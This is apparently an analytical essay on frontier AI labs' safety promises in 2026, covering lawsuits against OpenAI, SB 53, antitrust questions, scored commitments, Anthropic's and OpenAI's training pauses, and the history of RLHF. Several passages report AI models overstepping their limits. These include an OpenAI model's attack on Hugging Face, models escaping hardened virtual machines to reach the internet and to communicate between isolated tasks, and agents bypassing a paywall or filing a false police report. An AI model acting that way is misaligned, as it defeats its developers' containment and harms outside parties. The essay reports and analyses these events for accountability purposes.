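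OpenAI's spokesperson said that since the attack the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

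The point about other labs is a reasonable reply to the accusation of carelessness, because courts consider what the rest of an industry does. It is weaker against the accusation of deception, because if every lab struggled to contain its agents, that was a reason not to promise constant oversight. Anything OpenAI published after July also can't make an earlier assurance true. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but he says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

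### The state suits over ChatGPT

The eight states that sued on 14 October allege that ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. According to Boone, they also say the chatbot feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

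If the states' allegations are true, OpenAI's safety statements are linked to the harm much more directly than in California's case. Some parents would have let their children use ChatGPT because OpenAI presented it as safe, and their families would have been harmed as a result. In California's case, Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, but nobody claims that the attack succeeded because Hugging Face believed OpenAI's promises about sandboxes.

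Florida had already sued in June, alleging that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while hiding serious risks, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements but makes the other allegations on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove later. Public statements are convenient for plaintiffs, who can collect them before a court gives them access to internal documents.

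Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding danger, while the nonprofits rely on the labs' open discussion of it. Both could be right, since they mean different dangers. A forecast that superintelligence could end humanity gives a depressed teenager's parents no information about what a chatbot might say to their child, so OpenAI could hardly use it as a defence.

### False statements under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

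The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. These rules would therefore not cover an assurance about children's use of ChatGPT, though they might cover one about sandboxes for models that can hack.

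A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a sandbox was secure, when the engineers knew it was leaking, might meet the first condition but not the second.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. A lab that tried to impress investors by overstating its model's ability to design a bioweapon could violate it, so on paper the law covers the hype that critics complain about. In practice, an honest forecast of disaster is legally safe even if it proves badly wrong, and proving that a forecast was dishonest would take evidence of what the speaker believed.

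Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A developer can also be penalised for failing to follow its own framework, even if it said nothing false about it. A published framework is therefore closer to a binding promise, though the lab wrote it and can revise it.

The alleged lack of monitoring at OpenAI seems like the kind of failure SB 53 was meant to catch, but the title page of Bonta's complaint instead cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law, which is older, suits him better in some ways because it has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion, and its ban on "unlawful" practices lets him sue over violations of other statutes. SB 53's reporting rules also may not have covered the July attack, because a loss of control in itself counts as a reportable incident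 only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Warnings as admissions

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court to halt frontier development at five companies. The plaintiffs need little argument of their own that AI is dangerous because the defendants have already said so, and they agree, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

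The nonprofits quote the head of nearly every company they are suing. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The nonprofits also cite a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and the warning about insurers in Anthropic's amended prospectus.

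They also cite recent incidents to show that the danger has already begun. These include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Two of these involved Anthropic's models, according to the news stories they rely on.

Evidence law favours this strategy. Courts usually don't let a party use a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they make an exception when the statement is the opposing party's own. The nonprofits can therefore quote Amodei's 25% against Anthropic. To prove that its models are safe, Anthropic would have to call witnesses rather than quote its own assurances. Plaintiffs suing tobacco companies spent years extracting internal memos to show what the companies knew,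 whereas the chief executives of AI labs have acknowledged the risks in interviews.

Some of the quotations are more useful to the plaintiffs than others. Altman's essay appeared in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, so it is hard to call it a statement by OpenAI, though it does show what its future chief executive believed. Musk's remark dates from 2014, long before he started the AI company that the nonprofits are suing. Anthropic's insurance warning is recent and is formally a company statement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said only that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including keeping humanity in control, which gives the plaintiffs much less evidence to use.

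Even the best quotation proves only part of the case. A company can know that future systems could cause a catastrophe without knowing that this year's training is unlawful. On the unfairness claim, a court would probably weigh the harm from the companies' work against its benefits, and the warnings are evidence only of the harm. The nonprofits also have to show that they themselves lost money or property, a requirement that California voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004. A 2023 decision by the state's highest court makes this easier by letting an organisation count staff time it diverted to respond to the practice it is challenging.

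The remedy may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. California judges sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle questions of complex economic policy, and whether the country should stop developing frontier AI is a very large question of that kind. An order against all five companies would at least weaken the usual excuse that a lab that stops will be overtaken, since its main American rivals would have to stop too, but it would not bind labs in China.

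The suit also puts the companies in an awkward position. They could argue that their leaders exaggerated, but this would support critics who think the warnings were hype. If Anthropic's lawyers dismissed the 25% figure as loose talk, for example, that would be better evidence about the company's sincerity than most of its speeches. Alternatively, the companies could stand by the warnings and argue that careful development is still the best available course.

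### Calls for restraint and the antitrust laws

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of three rival labs quickly endorsed it. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four oil companies agreed to pump less oil, they would break it, because drivers would pay more. Slower AI progress could similarly hurt chatbot subscribers if they kept paying $20 a month for models that improved less than they would have under competition.

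The subscribers have to prove an agreement, though, and four people can say the same thing in public without having agreed to. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs can't get past the opening stage of an antitrust case just by describing parallel behaviour that the companies might have chosen independently. The speed of the endorsements suggests coordination, but the chief executives may have posted quickly because a rival's essay was all over the news. The subscribers' case would be much stronger if they found messages from before 12 September about who would slow down and by how much. They would also need to show that they had been harmed, which is difficult when OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within days of the call.

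The law gives special protection to part of what the labs did. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through organisations that only looked independent, to get laws that would hurt the trucking business. The truckers sued, and in *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors from jointly asking the government for a law, even if they aim to damage a rival. This is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after that case and another from 1965. It covers requests like Amodei's for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could talk to one another about safety.

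The protection covers companies that ask the government to act, but not agreements among competitors to limit competition. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were trying to influence the government, but their refusal was still an agreement among competitors. Good intentions don't excuse such agreements either. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument in 1978 because a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

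So the labs may jointly ask Congress to pause all large training runs, and each may pause on its own. If they privately agreed not to train a larger model before March, the doctrine would not protect them, and arguing that racing is unsafe might sound a lot like the engineers' argument. Oddly, antitrust law gives much more protection to regulatory capture, the self-serving plan that critics most often suspect, than to a sincere private deal to slow down, provided the companies pursue capture by lobbying.

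### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a promise to keep it a non-profit working for humanity's benefit. By then he had a competing AI company, so his motives were open to question, but the suit raised a real legal issue about whether a court can hold founders to an idealistic mission that donors gave money to support.

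In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company while Musk's lawsuit went on, partly because it was debatable whether old emails and public posts had created a contract or a charitable trust. In early 2026 she found enough evidence to hold a trial. But in May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and she adopted its finding.

The case therefore left open whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding and whether anyone had broken them. OpenAI won, but without a court approving its conduct. When a lab drifts away from a commitment over several years, future plaintiffs may be unsure when it broke the promise, and the deadline for suing may pass in the meantime.

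Bonta had more success outside court. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general negotiated conditions with the company. One requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. This commitment is much narrower than the hopes of 2015, but OpenAI made it in writing to officials who can sue, and one of them has now sued.

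### Would a lab seeking only legal safety talk like this?

A lab whose lawyers approved every public sentence and cared only about lawsuits would put detailed warnings in its prospectus and product instructions. It would rarely give assurances, would commit to almost nothing in them, and would not promise the UN that it would slow down as much as necessary. Its chief executive would never put a number on the chance of disaster and would leave calls for regulation to a trade association.

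Meta comes closest to this, at least judging by the quotation from Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI are much further from it. A desire for legal protection can't explain Amodei's estimate of 25%, which has no obvious legal benefit and is now in a complaint that seeks to stop his company's main business.

Early warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity because they carried little apparent legal risk. Altman had no AI company to protect in early 2015, and for years afterwards a suit like the nonprofits' must have seemed far-fetched. The leaders' current warnings are better evidence because they know that plaintiffs can use them in court. Amodei published another long essay about the danger on 30 November, less than three weeks after the nonprofits sued. He may still have judged that appealing to recruits and politicians was worth the legal risk, so the essay is evidence against a purely legal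 motive but not against a commercial one.

The labs also show signs of legal caution. Five days after the subscribers' suit, Altman told the UN that OpenAI had previously slowed down "unilaterally", a word an antitrust lawyer would recommend. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model also did not depend on its rivals. But a lab that simply wanted to act before the others agreed would have done the same.

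The alleged assurances about testing are the hardest to explain as legal protection. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight of its experiments, the promise gave it almost no protection and gave California grounds for a case. A company might make such a promise to reassure customers and officials, or because the people writing the posts believed it.

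## Safety promises compared with what the labs did

Courts test one promise at a time, and most of the suits against the labs are far from a verdict. Researchers have scored the promises of many companies. The scores show roughly whether labs keep their promises, but the history of particular promises is more revealing.

### Two attempts to score the promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect their weights and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July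 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

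Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weak protection would be serious, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate proof of protection. Companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the signatories also build few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

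High scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish. This treats the companies evenly but favours those that write a lot about themselves, and a newspaper report of a broken promise can't lower a company's score. The scores also don't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without signing.

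*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, examines how much the labs promise. It grades the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

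| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Public proof that a company kept its commitments | How much a company's framework commits it to |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30, yes or no | 65, weighted |
| Typical score | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) |
| Best | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Worst | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The framework scores are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to learn how to manage risk, and SaferAI's own people helped devise the benchmark. It is fairer to compare each lab with what others already do. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

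Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A lab that promises to consider a pause, as appropriate, if a model poses a severe risk could continue training despite that risk and still keep its promise. A low score here may only show that a lab's promises are hard to break, and isn't evidence that the lab breaks them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly justifying the changes.

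### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received the fifth of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do".

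OpenAI's wording gave it some flexibility. "Secured to date" based the amount on the computing power the company had in July 2023. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 three years later, it had promised the team 20 units, or 2% of the later total. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027.

In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This version is much easier to satisfy because many activities can count as safety efforts, though it sounds more generous because it is no longer tied to 2023. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Monitoring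 is useful, but it isn't the superintelligence research that OpenAI promised computing resources for.

The evidence that OpenAI broke its original pledge is fairly strong, though it comes from unnamed sources and the complaint of a man who had just resigned. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power the team received.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic said this would oblige it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. This was firmer than most promises frontier labs had made, because it named both an action and the condition that would trigger it.

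On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained the promise in that form. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk. It now promises to delay development only if it is leading the AI race and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

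Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were racing ahead. The company's other reasons were that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had become hostile to regulation, and that the highest levels of security were probably out of reach for any company without government help. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

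The change weakened the promise in two ways. The new policy no longer requires a lab in second place to stop. Anthropic also makes both judgements that a delay now depends on, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that the company should have stopped and didn't.

### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy made a similar allowance.

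A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker can lead to weaker safeguards at every lab without any of them breaking a promise. Suppose three labs have such a clause. The first releases a risky model, the second relaxes its rules to just above the first lab's, and the third cites both to justify relaxing its own. Stelling and colleagues make this point about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. The reasoning behind the clause is still respectable, because if anyone can already get help with a bioweapon from one company's model, a second company protects few people by withholding the same help.

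OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment at least makes the clause easier to police than a phrase like "as appropriate". When the framework came under strain in August 2026, the company tightened its rules. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said some of the new safeguards went further than the framework required and that the company would revise the framework with the help of outside organisations.

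### OpenAI stops training, twice

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a model called Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at the "critical" level during development, before release. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for concern.

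For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned such run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman said no single event had led to the pause. Researchers had seen capabilities rise faster than expected, along with varying degrees of misalignment.

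The pause came at a commercially awkward time. 刘 reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, while Anthropic was reporting more than $11.5 billion and OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. A company that cared only about growth would have had a strong reason to keep training. But Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, so much of the commercial effect would come later. Some users quoted in the same article suspected the pause was marketing, and one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

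The monitoring may prove a better sign of commitment than the pause. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, while monitoring adds 20% to the computing that OpenAI monitors. That is a much bigger share, though of a smaller total, and it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

But OpenAI was also starting to do things it should already have been doing. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledged that the company had tools before the Hugging Face attack that could detect what a model intended to do. It hadn't used them in that evaluation because it underestimated the model. This is relevant to California's allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its framework called for, though failing to monitor one evaluation doesn't prove that OpenAI had no monitoring system.

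The August measures also failed. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced in late October that it was resuming training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving the work into offline environments and having the company's strongest models attack them. Those models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

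These discoveries make it harder to dismiss the second pause as theatre, since OpenAI found real holes and published an account of them. They also show how far its containment in the summer fell short of the "strict control" that California alleges it advertised. Pausing after its models had got out was better than carrying on, but a company facing angry customers and a group of attorneys general might have done the same even if it cared little about catastrophe.

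### What Amodei proposed, and what Anthropic did

Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress partly because, he said, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Under his proposed three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

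The second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law based on this. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models.

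The delay moved pretraining from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explained that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The extra weeks were mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and he wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other steps Anthropic took. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has already held up some launches. More than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, and dozens moved earlier. For 14 days after training any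 model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make later models more capable.

### Six weeks or three days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland writes that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and look for better training methods while the new model is delayed.

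Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Amodei wanted time to secure the weights and improve alignment. If the weights are much harder to steal in January, the delay will have served its purpose even if it postpones dangerous AI by only three days.

The two do conflict over sacrifice, though. If Lifland is right, the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, so it can't set the company back much in the race either. Its main loss would then be the income it forgoes by launching a product later. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as the essay contained much more than the delay.

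The 14-day wait drew less attention but could matter more. In the forecasters' model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

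Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to impose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near a precipice and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei can reply that a voluntary wait holds back only Anthropic, whereas a legal one would also hold back its rivals, and he describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may be extended.

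Their real disagreement is about stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". But he doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, a weakness Stelling and colleagues found throughout the frameworks.

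In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever safeguards fell behind. In November it did roughly what that commitment had required, holding back a training run because alignment and security weren't yet good enough. A score based only on its written commitments would have fallen in February and missed the improvement in its conduct in November.

### Can outsiders check?

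Replying to StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether anyone could know that the delay wasn't safetywashing, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would expose it. That is possible, but a company should be able to show that it kept its word without relying on a whistleblower.

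Evaluators inside the company could do the job better. In September, Amodei promised to admit them, and by mid-October Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

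This promise had a visible outcome, and Anthropic kept it within about five weeks. It is also risky for the labs, because an evaluator with an employee's access could find out whether a training run had really been scheduled for November, or whether the safeguards in a framework were switched on. Neither of the scoring studies could cover this kind of information.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look a little better than it is, because examiners are in a bank by law and the bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's first reports will be more informative than the agreement, particularly if they contain something Anthropic would rather not have published.

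### What the labs told California

What labs tell legislators can also undercut their public statements. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a well-documented case because several companies put their positions in writing.

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Two months later OpenAI and six other companies signed the White House commitments. SB 1047 was in some ways milder than licensing. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

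In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to oppose the bill. He argued that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision, and that the bill would only require large labs to do what they had already committed to.

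Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic at first asked for changes, especially limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk, who already had his own AI company, said the state should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

OpenAI's position was consistent on its face, since Altman had asked for a federal agency and this was a California bill. But Congress wasn't close to creating that agency, so opposing the bill meant having no binding rule for the time being. The federal argument became much harder to believe in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". By September 2026 Altman was again calling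 for regulation and for independent testing before release.

Anthropic's record is better, though not faultless. It asked legislators to weaken the bill before saying anything favourable about it, but its requests were public and specific, and it moved towards support once it had got most of what it wanted. It later endorsed the narrower SB 53.

### Bad faith, competition or new evidence

Outsiders can't tell from a broken promise alone why a lab broke it. The lab may never have meant to keep the promise, or it may have been sincere but found that keeping it would put the lab too far behind its rivals. It may also have learned something that made the promise look like a mistake.

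The best evidence of bad faith would date from when the promise was made. If OpenAI's leaders promised the safety team a fifth of their computing power in July 2023 without budgeting for it, or exchanged messages that month saying the team would never get it, they misled the public. If they set the chips aside and took them back when demand for ChatGPT grew, competition is the better explanation. The failure to settle how to calculate the 20% suggests poor planning, but that could reflect carelessness rather than bad faith. New evidence explains very little of the broken promise, because OpenAI didn't claim to have discovered that the problem needed less computing power.

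A lab that broke a promise only because its rivals wouldn't match it should support a rule that binds them all. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, since it supported SB 53 and Amodei outlined a federal law. But competitive pressure is a weaker excuse if the lab could have foreseen it. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it had considered what careless ones might do, as its own footnote shows. It may have hoped that they would copy its promise, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish their own frameworks within months. Even so, it could have included the condition about competitors in its original pledge to pause, when people were deciding how far to trust the company.

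A lab that cites new evidence for changing a promise should be able to produce that evidence, and people with no stake in the company should find it persuasive. For example, METR and others could check Anthropic's point that tests had failed to give clear answers. Evidence about a fast-moving technology should lead a lab to tighten some promises and loosen others, so a lab would deserve suspicion if every revision made its work easier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened written commitments in 2025 and early 2026, then tightened their practice from August onwards.

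Altman's changing views on regulation are harder to excuse. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, which if anything strengthened the case for the licences he had proposed. The more obvious change was in Washington, where a new administration opposed regulation, so his first reversal looks like an attempt to accommodate it. His second reversal is more to his credit. It followed an attack by his own company's models and put him at odds with a president who calls talk of such risks a hoax.

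## Whether safety work and safety motives speed up capability work

A lab could keep all its promises and still bring dangerous AI closer through its safety work. Critics describe three ways this might happen. A technique that researchers invent for safety can also improve products. People who want a careful lab to lead the field can end up creating another competitor. And a reputation for safety can attract staff and money that the lab uses partly for capability work.

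### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The usual example of a safety technique that improved products is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a pretrained language model, which can continue a text plausibly but doesn't reliably do what anyone asks. If someone types "How do I boil an egg?", the model may produce more questions about eggs instead of an answer.

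Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. After many thousands of these choices, the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the developers adjust it until the scores fit people's choices under the formula

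$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some limit, the language model would learn strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. So the developers penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with, $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

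$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a clear answer (score 1) 20% of the time and a rambling one (score 0) 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of a clear answer become $0.2 \times e^2 = 1.48$ to 0.8, so it now appears 65% of the time.

RLHF appealed to safety researchers because nobody can write down everything people want, but people can often recognise the better of two answers. It makes a model pleasant to use for the same reason. It works less well when people can't judge the answers, which is likely to happen more often as models become more capable.

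### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people straight away. In the paper that followed, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between two short video clips about 900 times. A team under Geoffrey Irving then applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Others at OpenAI adapted the method for products, which led to InstructGPT in early 2022.

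OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

That month Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, answered critics who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. These critics argue that RLHF makes models more useful, that useful models earn more money, that the money brings dangerous AI sooner, and that the gain in safety is too small to make up for it.

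Christiano accepts that RLHF makes models more useful but thinks it made little difference to revenue at the time, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thinks companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guesses that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Some of that speedup might not last, because holding AI back now could lead to a faster and more abrupt catch-up later. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder safety problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails.

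In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought the free, simple chat interface mattered more, along with years of progress that the public hadn't noticed.

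Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These estimates cover the whole product, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

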